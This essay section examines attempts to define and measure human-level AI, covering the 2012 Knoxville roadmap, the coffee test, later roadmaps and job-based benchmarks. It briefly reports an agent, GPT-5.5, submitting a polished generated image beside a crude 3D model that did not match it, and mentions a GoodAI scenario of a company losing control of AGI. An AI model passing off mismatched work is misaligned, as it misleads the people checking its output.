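Adams and colleagues next described the world a general intelligence must cope with and the cognitive architecture it would need, meaning the machinery of memory, reasoning and learning that a system brings to every task. They adopted, with small changes, two lists from Laird and Wray's *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI* (2010). The first list gives eight characteristics of environments, tasks and agents, and the second gives twelve requirements for a cognitive architecture derived from those characteristics.

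The eight characteristics are:

- C1: the environment is complex, with diverse, interacting objects that have an internal structure.
- C2: it is dynamic and open, so the agent can't rely on a fixed catalogue of objects and events.
- C3: the regularities that matter to a task occur on several time scales.
- C4: other agents affect how well the agent does.
- C5: tasks can be complex, diverse and new.
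- C6: the interactions between agent, environment and tasks are complex and limited.
- C7: the agent has limited computing resources.
- C8: the agent exists continuously over a long time.

A shared kitchen has all of these. Chess has an opponent, but its pieces and rules never change, and a chess program doesn't need to keep operating between games. Adams and colleagues expected the list to rule out most narrow AI at the outset.

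The requirements, numbered R0 to R11, concern the agent. Under R0, it must take on new tasks without anyone reprogramming it. Laird and Wray had asked for a structure that stayed fixed for all tasks, but the Knoxville group wanted to allow a system that changes its own structure as it grows, as long as the programmer doesn't change it. R1 requires a symbol system, which represents things by tokens that the agent can combine and manipulate. R2 to R8 require the agent to hold and use several kinds of knowledge, such as knowledge tied to one sense, large and diverse bodies of fact, beliefs that do not depend on what it currently perceives, and knowledge about its own thinking. R9 requires it to be able to deliberate either briefly or at length. R10 and R11 require many forms of learning, including learning bit by bit while it acts.

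The two lists are connected. For instance, an agent in a world where things change out of sight needs to believe that the milk is in the fridge even when the door is shut. But R1 is a claim about how the machine works inside, and people could still dispute whether a system that copes with the kitchen has symbols in the required sense. In Wang's terms, the roadmap defined its goal by capability and then described the path to it largely by function.

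Adams and colleagues also adopted two problems from Laird and Wray. The first was to find tasks that involve all eight characteristics at once, so that a system must address every requirement. The second was that an architecture that meets some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the rest. The workshop addressed the first problem and left the second to individual projects, so a team could not use the roadmap to find out that its architecture could not be extended.

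### Childhood as a landscape

The landscape is a chart with a theory of child development on each axis. The vertical axis, for individual capability, uses the psychologist Jean Piaget's four stages. In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to two, infants learn to reach, grasp, crawl and look for hidden objects. In the preoperational stage, from two to six, children acquire language, drawing and mental images but can't yet coordinate them logically. In the concrete operational stage, from six to adolescence, they learn to reason about classes and numbers. In the formal operational stage, which begins in adolescence, they learn to use deductive logic and reason about hypothetical events.

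The horizontal axis, for social and cultural engagement, comes from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Its first division is internalisation, in which a child who has been thinking out loud begins to think silently. The second is the zone of proximal development, the things a child can do with help but not yet alone. The third is the tools of intellectual adaptation, such as books and calculators, which children inherit from their culture. Human development runs diagonally across the chart, from birth to full human-level intelligence.

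Adams and colleagues treat Piaget's and Vygotsky's theories as complementary descriptions of one process, though many people consider them to be at odds. A more practical difficulty is that only the vertical axis has real stages. People never outgrow the zone of proximal development, since a toddler and a doctoral student both have things they can do only with help. A milestone's height on the chart therefore corresponds roughly to an age, but its horizontal position is much harder to interpret.

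### Fourteen competencies in no set order

The workshop also listed 14 areas of human competence: perception, attention, memory, learning, reasoning, planning, motivation, emotion, communication, social interaction, modelling oneself and others, actuation (moving and using tools), building and creation, and quantitative skill. Each has subareas. Motivation, for example, includes altruism and deferred gratification. Quantitative skill covers only counting, arithmetic with small numbers, comparing quantities and measuring with simple tools.

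Adams and colleagues called the list intuitive and said that cognitive science could not yet supply a rigorous one. They cared less about the particular entries than about the habit of working through a broad range of them. Without such a list, they thought, a researcher could too easily choose only tasks that suited the test environment.

The researchers considered ordering the competencies but decided against it. Theories of child development propose an order, but AI projects pursued the competencies in radically different ones. Researchers in developmental robotics and deep learning usually started with perception and movement, hoping to reach language and inference later, while those on logic-based projects did the reverse. The roadmap was meant to get participants to cooperate, and any official order would have implied that some of them were working backwards.

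For the same reason, they let a project "finesse" the abilities it wasn't working on. A team studying reasoning could use a crude substitute for vision, or even a human stand-in, until someone built the real thing. This was sensible for a small field with incompatible programs, but it meant the roadmap gave no advice about what to do next, which is one of the things a funder would most want from it.

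### Seven scenarios

Each milestone is a scenario, which combines a set of tasks with an environment and some assumptions about how the system interacts with it. Adams and colleagues insisted on this combination because a task can change completely when the setting does. For example, engineers who had built self-driving cars for a desert competition had to rethink a good deal when the next competition moved to city streets.

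*General video-game learning* requires a system to succeed at a wide variety of games, including some its developers have never seen. The system gets only the picture, the sound and a controller, and must work out the rules by playing. The games could range from Pong or something simpler to three-dimensional games such as Half-Life.

*Preschool learning* puts a robot or a virtual character in a nursery with areas for blocks, conversation, ball play and acting. The robot or character need not imitate a child exactly but should show similar thinking, which researchers could check with tests psychologists already use on children.

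In *reading comprehension*, the system works through the grade-school reading curriculum and its assessments. It begins with picture books, where much of the story is in the pictures, and ends with criticism, judging an author's purpose and fairness.

In *story or scene comprehension*, a system would translate between media, for example by turning a written story into a film sequence or describing a cartoon in words. Researchers could give children the same material for comparison.

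In *School learning*, a virtual student appears on a big screen in a real high-school classroom. It receives the lesson as symbols, transcribed by hidden staff if necessary, so it doesn't have to see or hear. It is judged on its marks, its relations with the other students, and its effect on how well they learn.

The sixth scenario is the *Wozniak test*, better known as the coffee test. The paper announces seven scenarios but gives only six a heading. Gruetzemacher and Paradice identify the seventh as Nilsson's employment test, so the last milestone is the roadmap's end goal.

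### The coffee test

In a 2007 interview, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that any robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar house. One of the Knoxville participants based a test on this remark.

The robot starts at the door of an ordinary house or flat. It has to find the bell or knock, explain itself to the householder and go in when invited. Then it must find the kitchen, locate the coffee and the equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots. The robot may ask questions, and will probably need to, but nobody may physically help it.

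Adams and colleagues described parts of this in more detail. The robot must follow a gesture towards the kitchen and avoid hitting people, furniture and pets. It should also respond appropriately if it has knocked at the wrong door or isn't welcome. If the top of the coffee pot is missing, it should work out that a drip pot can do without one but a percolator can't. They thought the hardest part was coordinating all these abilities when nobody has set up the task in advance. They estimated that a ten-year-old with a week's practice in various homes could make coffee in the vast majority of houses.

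They also thought that cheating would be extremely difficult, and the participant gave an economic reason in the account for the Foresight Institute. A team could program most of the movements needed by hand, but it would be much cheaper to build a coffee maker into the robot. The only economical way to pass honestly is to give the robot a general ability to learn chores. This reasoning assumes that the team wants to limit its costs, but a company eager to announce a pass might not.

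The test became more important as people repeated it. Its proposer called it a *pons asinorum*, after the early theorem in Euclid that beginners had to get past. The 2012 paper describes it as the equivalent of a Turing test for AI with a body. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) listed it among possible operational definitions of AGI, though as an easier one than earning a university degree or doing people's jobs. By then, nobody had specified how many houses the robot must succeed in or how long it may take.

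### From competency to task to percentage

Adams and colleagues proposed making the landscape measurable by picking a competency, placing it in a scenario and writing a task. One row of their table covers theory of mind, the understanding that other people have beliefs of their own, which is part of the competency of modelling oneself and others. The scenario is the virtual preschool. In the task, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is in the room. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam comes back, Ben asks him where the ball is, and the tester asks the system where Sam thinks it is.

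The right answer is the red box. A system that tracks only the ball will say the blue one, so the question tests whether a system knows where somebody else believes the ball is, as well as where it actually is. The row lacks a performance metric. One correct answer might be luck, so a tester would have to decide how many variations to try and what score to require.

Most of this work remained to be done. The tasks in each of the seven scenarios were together supposed to cover all 14 competency areas, which makes 98 combinations of scenario and area. The table's ten examples cover nine of these. Adams and colleagues wanted the rest to be moderately broad families of tasks, partly because they knew that someone could otherwise handle a long list of tasks with a "big switch statement", a bundle of narrow programs and a rule for choosing among them.

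The researchers did offer a rough way to describe progress. If a system performed well on tasks covering 25 per cent of the competency areas (about four of the 14), in several of the scenarios, its makers could reasonably claim interesting progress. At 50 per cent (seven areas) they could claim very substantial progress, and at 90 per cent (about thirteen) they could say they were almost there.

These percentages count areas and don't measure how much work is left. A system that did well on everything except actuation would score 13 out of 14 and count as "almost there", even though it could not pick up a cup. If the last area is also the hardest, the final 7 per cent could take longer than the rest put together. Adams and colleagues called the assessment qualitative and said there was no obvious way to derive a precise measure from their lists.

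They also acknowledged that AGI researchers had no consensus on what general intelligence is, and that the scenarios barely touched art, negotiation, leadership, or tasks that combine many skills under pressure, such as a complicated rescue. They wrote that the competencies and Laird and Wray's criteria were most likely neither necessary nor sufficient, so a machine might reach human level without some of them, or meet them all and still fall short.

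This last admission weakens the earlier claims considerably. Laird and Wray had presented their requirements as necessary, though not yet sufficient, and the 2012 paper introduces the eight characteristics in much the same way. If the lists are neither necessary nor sufficient, they can't be used to confirm that a system has reached human-level intelligence or to rule out one that doesn't meet them. They remain useful for choosing a varied set of tests.

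### What became of the effort

The paper ends with an invitation to describe the scenarios in more detail, refine the competencies and write the missing tasks and metrics. Its authors thought there would be a proper capability roadmap only once this was done. The paper has 150 citations in Scopus, but in 2019 Gruetzemacher and Paradice still considered the Knoxville workshop the only systematic attempt to map the route. The organisers had hoped for a straightforward road and were disappointed. They concluded that human-level AI was more like a mountain peak, with many ways up and no way to tell from the bottom which is easiest.

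Some later roadmaps had fewer contributors, which avoided the problem of agreement. In *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu (2014) planned to develop a single architecture through several applications at once, including game characters, mobile robots, genomics and theorem proving. They thought the plan could take a decade or less, but by 2024 the architecture had not reached human level. In 2016 Tomas Mikolov, Armand Joulin and Marco Baroni proposed educating a machine in a simulated "kindergarten", where a scripted teacher sets tasks in language and rewards good answers. Gruetzemacher and Paradice say this is the only end-to-end account of how to train such a machine, but note that it made no concrete proposals for the harder stages.

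GoodAI, a company in Prague, founded the AI Roadmap Institute in December 2016 to compare existing roadmaps rather than write another. Marek Rosa of GoodAI planned a single, constantly updated visual summary showing where the roadmaps agreed, where they diverged and which testable milestones they contained. This was a promising response to the trouble at Knoxville because it didn't require anyone to give up their preferred approach.

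The institute soon turned to the danger of a race to build AGI. The last event on GoodAI's *Events* page is a May 2017 workshop on avoiding such a race, and two of the three publications in GoodAI's *Proposals* are on the same subject. One of them, GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018), follows an imaginary company through three possible futures. In one it releases AGI too early and loses control of it, in another it concentrates on safety, and in the third narrow AI gradually turns into AGI. These scenarios help people think about what companies might do, but the publication contains no capability milestones.

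Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, wanted to repeat the Knoxville exercise with a better method, scenario network mapping. In this method, 15 to 20 experts meet for four half-day sessions. One group works forward from present technologies while another works backward from different visions of AGI. They link each technology to what leads to it and what follows from it, then vote on what to keep. This produces a network of intersecting paths with a layer of milestones on top. Gruetzemacher and Paradice had tried the method once, with early-career researchers. It deals well with disagreement about how to reach AGI, but it doesn't resolve disagreement about what AGI is, because each group can work backward from its own vision.

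Other plans had different purposes. The Computing Research Association's *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) is about national research investment and compares what other governments had pledged. By 2026 some roadmaps had a later starting point. *From AGI to ASI* starts at AGI, where the Knoxville landscape ends, and sets out four pathways to superintelligence. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) still starts with the definition of AGI. It reviews definitions from AI companies and researchers, as well as the human benchmarks, before discussing any routes.

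### Where the scenarios stand in 2026

In 2019, Gruetzemacher and Paradice calculated that AI's advances in video games called 43.75 per cent of the Knoxville map into question, and that language models raised the total to arguably more than half. They rightly warned against treating these figures as a realistic measure of progress. The figures measure how much of the map certain boxes cover, and the video-game box is large only because games range from very easy to very hard.

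The table gives the position in December 2026. The middle column follows Gruetzemacher and Paradice's reading of the map.

| Scenario | Level of human development | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | All levels | Partly met |
| Preschool | Lower middle | Met for talk and simple puzzles, not for physical play |
| Story or scene | Lower middle to high | Largely met on a screen |
| Reading | Middle to high | Met, as far as school tests go |
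| School | Middle to high, with more use of tools | Academic part met, social part untested |
| Coffee test | High | Parts met separately |
| Nilsson's employment test | Highest | Not met |

Reading is the clearest success. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 710 out of 800 on the reading and writing part of the SAT, the American college entrance test, a level well beyond grade school. Current models can also describe a film clip in words and produce a clip from a written story. In school subjects, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports particularly notable advances in scientific reasoning.

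The school scenario was meant to test learning. In its example task, a student starts with a few basic concepts and works through a textbook using the techniques the book teaches. A language model has usually been trained on many such textbooks before the first lesson, so a high mark doesn't show that it learned anything in class. Nobody seems to have put a language model in a classroom for a term and asked the other students to evaluate it.

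The video game scenario called for playing unfamiliar games. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human baseline on all 57 games in a standard Atari collection, but it trained on each game separately. GPT-6 Astra came closer to what the Knoxville group had in mind, with a near-perfect score on exploring unfamiliar environments. However, it reached that score only with the better harness, and the test doesn't cover the commercial games the group listed.

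Language models can answer the preschool scenario's question about Sam and the ball, at least in its usual forms, but results on physical tasks like those at the blocks table are mixed. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports trials in which GPT-6 Astra, controlling two robot arms, put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but succeeded at a trickier task in only 2 of 20.

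Robots have now done many parts of the coffee test, but in different places. In *The age of household robots might finally be here*, Jacobs describes Memo, a wheeled robot from Sunday Robotics, making an espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View, California. It filled and tamped the filter, locked it into the machine, started the brewing and delivered the cup. The demonstration began at the counter, so it did not include entering a stranger's home or searching for the coffee.

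Other robots have worked in unfamiliar homes but have not made coffee there. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that a humanoid from the company Figure tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were not used in its training. It completed the whole task 56 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for a comparable model without pretraining on human behaviour. Apple trained a system called HALO in 1,000 virtual homes, and Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026) reports a 91 per cent success rate in real, unfamiliar interiors.

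HomeBody, a Stanford and Caltech experiment that the Berliner Zeitung also describes, may be the most similar to the coffee test. GPT-6 Astra directed a humanoid robot around a kitchen it had never seen. The robot collected bags of coffee on the kitchen island, threw out spoiled milk and, in a second task, found someone's medicine in a drawer without being told where it was. The robot was very slow, its finger motors overheated with long use, and the team had shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen.

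Putting the parts together will be harder than doing them one at a time. Suppose the coffee test has six stages (getting in, finding the kitchen, finding the supplies, brewing, pouring and serving) and a robot manages each one 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It will finish the whole job in

$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53$$

of its attempts, a little over half. To succeed in 95 per cent of houses, it would need to be more than 99 per cent reliable at every stage.

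Companies are nevertheless pursuing household robots. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reports on a San Francisco firm that wants to clean homes with humanoids. But folding a single towel was still news in December, when DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, called it one of robots' trickiest tasks yet. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day training a robot by guiding it as it pours the same cup of coffee, whereas the ten-year-old in the 2012 paper needed a week for the whole job.

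### Milestones in a different order

A child learns to grasp before learning to talk, and to talk before doing algebra. Machines have acquired these abilities in nearly the reverse order. They handle the deductive logic of Piaget's last stage well but are still unreliable at the reaching and grasping of his first. The Knoxville group could have expected something like this, because the roboticist Hans Moravec had pointed out in 1988 that it was easier to get computers to do well on adult intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

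The researchers did not predict the order in which a system would acquire the competencies. They declined to rank them, and several of their scenarios don't require a system to see or move. That caution looks wise now. They had named deep learning as an approach that would develop perception and movement before language, but deep-learning systems mastered language well before they could reliably handle a towel. However, arranging the scenarios by human age still implied an order, because readers are likely to assume that a system near the top of the chart has already passed through the stages below.

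The coffee test belonged late on the map, though partly for a different reason than the one behind its placement. It is high on the chart because it requires a lot of planning and coordination. HomeBody got much of its planning from a language model, but its fingers overheated and its grasps sometimes missed. Unlike children, machines are using abilities from the top of the chart to help them acquire the ones at the bottom.

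This changes what we can infer from a milestone. Childhood stages work as a scale because children reach them in roughly the same order, so reaching a later stage is good evidence of having reached the earlier ones. An examiner who passes a fifteen-year-old in physics doesn't need to check whether she can pour a cup of coffee, but would have to test a machine on both.

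## Can human level be defined by the jobs a system can do?

The 2012 roadmap took its goal from Nils Nilsson, who had proposed judging machines by the paid work they could do. Work is an attractive basis for a definition because we already divide it into named jobs, inspect the results and pay for them. But the definition also needs a rule for counting jobs, and the same machine can be human-level under one rule and not under another.

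### Nilsson's employment test

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nilsson (2005) suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of jobs on a list that machines can perform acceptably.

Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints a sample of the jobs Nilsson had in mind. They include computer programmer, paralegal, financial examiner, roofer's helper, dishwasher, home health aide, marriage and family counsellor, and housekeeping cleaner, whose work includes the coffee test. Nilsson expected some colleagues to protest that they would never automate all of these jobs. Since people do all of them, he replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

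He first wrote as if machines had to perform the jobs, but then required them only to show that they could. MIRI, which leaned towards his test as its working definition in 2013, gives one of his reasons, which is that many current jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. MIRI also suggested running the test by listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, like the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. It conceded that this is a bit unfair, because probably no single person could pass a long list of such exams. But it argued that many gifted people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that a fast-learning machine could complete the training much sooner.

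Nilsson claimed that a human-level machine would necessarily be able to do most paid jobs. But machines that together do most jobs may not be human-level, because engineers might have built a separate one for each job. Nilsson argued against that approach and wanted people to teach the jobs to a single general-purpose system, much as employers train people. Unless one system has to learn the jobs, the employment test measures how much work we have automated rather than how intelligent any one machine is.

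### What OpenAI changed

The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It differs from Nilsson's definition in nearly every phrase.

The Charter's requirement that a system be "highly autonomous" excludes one that does good work only while a person keeps correcting it. Nilsson's test didn't specify how much help a system could have. Most human employees have a manager, however, and the Charter's definition doesn't specify how much supervision a system can have and still count as highly autonomous.

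The word "outperform" makes OpenAI's standard higher than Nilsson's. Nilsson required a dishwashing system only to get the plates acceptably clean, whereas OpenAI's definition requires it to beat human dishwashers on speed, quality or cost.

"Most economically valuable work" replaces a count of jobs with something closer to the total monetary value of the work. People usually take the phrase to mean more than half of all work that has economic value, but it could also mean the work that is most valuable. Under the second reading, a system could qualify without being able to do less valuable work such as washing dishes.

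The definition refers to "systems" in the plural and doesn't mention learning, so a thousand specialised machines could satisfy it, which is the outcome Nilsson wanted to avoid. OpenAI now puts less emphasis on the term. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has published new principles that are less about a future AGI and more about the present, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

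### Why define it by work?

Either version lets people avoid the question of what intelligence is. A client can accept or reject an architect's floor plan without a theory of how the architect thinks. The plan also has a price, so its value can be added to that of a legal brief or a week of bookkeeping. There is no comparable unit for adding memory to social skill. Many people with no interest in machine intelligence also want to know whether a machine could do their job, which is one reason surveys of experts often ask about occupations.

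All this makes work a promising measure for a roadmap, where a funder would like to track progress with a single number, but there are several such numbers to choose from.

### An island with five occupations

On a hypothetical island, a hundred workers all work the same hours. A system becomes available that can do anything a person can do at a screen and nothing else.

| Occupation | Workers | Hourly wage | Total wages per hour | Can the system do the job? |
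|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carers | 40 | $15 | $600 | No |
| Builders | 20 | $20 | $400 | No |
| Clerks | 15 | $20 | $300 | Yes |
| Programmers | 15 | $60 | $900 | Yes |
| Lawyers | 10 | $100 | $1,000 | Yes |

If "most" means more than half, the system passes by number of occupations, because it can do three of the five, or 60 per cent. It fails by hours worked, because it can do only 40 per cent of them. It passes by wages, because it can do $2,200 worth of work out of $3,200, or 69 per cent.

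Suppose that lawyers spend a tenth of their time in court, where the system can't go. If only whole jobs count, the system gets no credit for lawyers. It then covers only two of the five occupations and 37.5 per cent of wages, so it fails by both measures. If tasks count separately, the same system gets credit for nine-tenths of lawyers' work and still passes by wages, with 66 per cent.

Physical work makes an even bigger difference. If we leave out the carers and builders, the system can do all the remaining work except in courtrooms. Leaving them out may be reasonable, since a lawyer who becomes paralysed can't lay bricks but is just as intelligent as before. But the definition then excludes the jobs of 60 of the island's 100 workers.

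We also have to decide whose work the system must match. A system better than six of ten lawyers outperforms a typical lawyer, but clients who can afford the other four may keep hiring them.

Finally, the system may be able to do work that nobody gives it. In a labour-market study, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cites an estimate that language models could in theory help with 94 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations. It contrasts this with what people use Claude for at work. The AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo also separates what AI will be able to do from what people will allow it to do. People might keep their jobs even if machines did everything better. The Foresight Institute article points to the economic law of comparative advantage, by which a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still hires one because her time is worth more in court. We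 therefore can't use employment figures to determine whether a machine has passed Nilsson's test, and somebody has to give it the work and check whether it can do it.

### Testing machines on paid work

The Remote Labor Index does this with freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, mostly by buying past work from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include animations, floor plans, product designs and games. Each comes with the brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

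The researchers gave the briefs and files to AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task on their own. Three people then compared each result with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The "automation rate" is the share of projects for which a majority said yes.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5 per cent. Some agents handed in corrupted files, or eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 in November, about twice GPT-6 Astra's score. Better models explain only part of the rise. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center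 for AI Safety also supplied over 30 professional applications, allowed up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent to criticise the first agent's drafts.

The first results included a small real example of the island's problem. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1 per cent against 1.7), but GPT-5's were worth more ($1,180 against $858). The percentages amount to about five projects and four, too few to tell us much about the models, but the results show that the ranking can depend on whether we count projects or dollars.

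Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built OpenAI's benchmark, *GDPval*, from jobs in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product. Within each sector they picked the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60 per cent of the work was digital, which gave them 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task took an expert seven hours on average.

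For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled human and machine results. In October 2025 they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the human's 47.6 per cent of the time. OpenAI has since developed GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this version than GPT-6 Astra. That gain can't be added to the 47.6 per cent because the two versions use different tasks.

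The research group Epoch AI tried a version of the employment test limited to the work of its own office. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards staff apply to one another's work. In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two in the title, and found that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

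### Why one model gets such different marks

Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index and, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, 51.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. It was not good enough for Epoch to hire. The gap between tests was wider in October 2025, when the best model came close to experts on GDPval but the best agent failed 97.5 per cent of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects.

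Part of the explanation is that the tests sample different work. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of design, video, audio and architecture, where agents often couldn't see their own mistakes. GDPval has more of the documents and spreadsheets that language models handle well. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to select work by its share of GDP at all. Their benchmark covers fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. This makes sense for comparing the latest models, but a high score would be little evidence of how well a model can do most work.

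The scoring rules differ too. Epoch's 65 per cent is an average over the requirements in a marking scheme. A system that met 13 of 20 requirements on every task would score 65 per cent but might never produce anything an employer could use. On the Remote Labor Index, work that a client would narrowly reject scores zero.

A job also involves working out what the client wants. GDPval's instructions contain all the necessary context, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions included less of it. Epoch's tasks require the model to gather the context itself, as a new employee would.

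The choice of judge can matter as much as any of these. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. The automated judge gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8 per cent, while human judges gave it 8.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. A judge would notice the mismatch only by opening the 3D file, and current agents are not good at using 3D software.

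A roadmap could still use any of these tests for a milestone if it fixed the tasks, the harness and the judges. Putting the milestones in order would be harder. Sorting projects by how long they take people would not sort them by difficulty for agents, because the Center for AI Safety found that success on the index does not fall as human working time rises. Agents can finish in minutes some coding jobs that take people a long time, and still fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

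### What if the jobs change?

When machines take over part of a job, people tend to reorganise the rest. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of copying what people did, so human-level ability may be irrelevant to its usefulness. Hernández-Orallo writes that in fields AI has changed, people have moved to tasks such as setting goals and monitoring the machines. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that clients were combining tasks in new ways.

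Prices change as well. Suppose the system's arrival on the island cuts programmers' pay from $60 to $20 an hour and lawyers' from $100 to $40. The system can do the same work as before, but that work now accounts for $1,000 of a $2,000 wage bill. This is half rather than "most", so a system that used to pass the test based on wages now fails it. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that AI will change the value of human expertise, and that it is very difficult to know which occupations will thrive. If a definition uses current prices, the goal may move further away as machines approach it, because the work they do well becomes cheap.

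The obvious remedy is to use the jobs and prices of a set date, much as statisticians measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods. The Remote Labor Index already uses a fixed set of projects. But if the test used the jobs and prices of 2025, a machine that passed it in 2040 would have shown only that it could do the work of 2025.

Mazeika and colleagues think this would still tell us a lot, because an AI that could do all current remote work would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs too. The electronic calculator, by contrast, replaced people who did sums for a living but could not learn their next jobs. They add the condition that the AI must not have overfitted, meaning learned only to pass this particular set of tasks. I think that condition matters most, and the way to check it is to give the AI a job that did not exist when its developers trained it.

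### Could narrow machines do most of the work?

In 1800 most American workers farmed. Machines now do nearly all the labour those farmers did, but nobody thinks a combine harvester has general intelligence. If a test for human-level AI had been based on the jobs of 1800, machines would have passed it long ago.

MIRI describes a modern equivalent called "Kludge AI", which researchers would make by combining the best narrow programs into one system. It would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most. With enough narrow programs, though, it might do most jobs and still be unable to learn a new one. MIRI also admits that a researcher in the 1960s might have taken a self-driving car as a sign of AGI, without foreseeing that Google's engineers would simplify the problem by mapping the roads precisely beforehand.

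Whether this matters depends on what the definition is for. A government planning for unemployment has little reason to care whether one machine or a thousand caused it, so the Charter's definition serves it well enough. A practical reply is that building a separate system for each of thousands of jobs would be very expensive, and that the systems now making progress on work benchmarks are general models.

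That is a fact about costs, however, so a definition of human-level intelligence can't rely on it. The definition needs a condition like Nilsson's, that a single system be tested on jobs its developers did not prepare it for, with about as much training as a new employee would get. This makes the employment test partly a test of learning.

### Intelligence that nobody pays for

People also use their intelligence to raise children, keep friends, settle family quarrels and decide how to vote. A woman who leaves an office job to look after her father does not become less intelligent, but the wage count no longer includes her work. The count can also understate paid work. The island's carers do 40 per cent of the hours but earn only 19 per cent of the wages. Their share reflects what employers will pay, which is a poor guide to how much understanding the work takes.

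A defender of job tests can reply that much unpaid activity has a paid counterpart. Nilsson's list includes a home health aide and a family counsellor, and a machine that did both jobs well would have many of the abilities that people use at home. This is a good reason to keep such jobs on the list and to count them by hours. The reply helps less with the current benchmarks, because they exclude the paid work that most resembles unpaid activity. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that involves dealing with the client or belonging to a team, and GDPval excludes tasks that require people to communicate with one another.

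### Two jobs in detail

In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested a job test that includes much of what the benchmarks leave out. He found human-level intelligence too murky to use directly, so he chose two jobs and described what a machine would need to do them as well as a person. He says he could just as well have chosen other jobs.

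Brooks's eldercare worker is a robot that helps an old man, Rodney, keep living at home. It tidies up, reaches high shelves, cooks, and eventually lifts Rodney out of bed and helps him in the bathroom. It must tell a relative from a delivery driver, and perhaps warn Rodney's daughter at the door that he is cranky and why. As his speech deteriorates, it has to work out what he means by "the red thing over there". One morning it may notice that his pyjamas are wet, and he may ask it not to tell his children. Brooks expects a robot with human-level intelligence to weigh Rodney's privacy against his health and explain its decision.

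The other agent, a services logistics planner, needs no body. A hospital might ask it to plan a dialysis ward, including the layout, machines, staff and flow of work, then ask it to explain its reasons and change the requirements. Brooks wants the task to be entirely new, so he asks us to suppose that nobody has ever designed a dialysis ward. He notes that senior military officers can face assignments of this size in an unexpected conflict.

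Two jobs are a tiny sample compared with Nilsson's thousands, and a determined company could build a specialised product for either. But the descriptions are specific enough to show a research group what its system lacks, which a percentage of GDP can't do. The planner's task also deals with the problem that jobs change over time, by making novelty part of the work. A tester today would have to replace the dialysis ward with something nobody has written about, because language models' training data includes text about dialysis wards. The eldercare job would be harder to turn into a test, because Brooks expects Rodney to live with the robot for ten or twenty years, and much of the robot's job is adapting as he declines.

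## Can human level be defined by matching human cognitive abilities?

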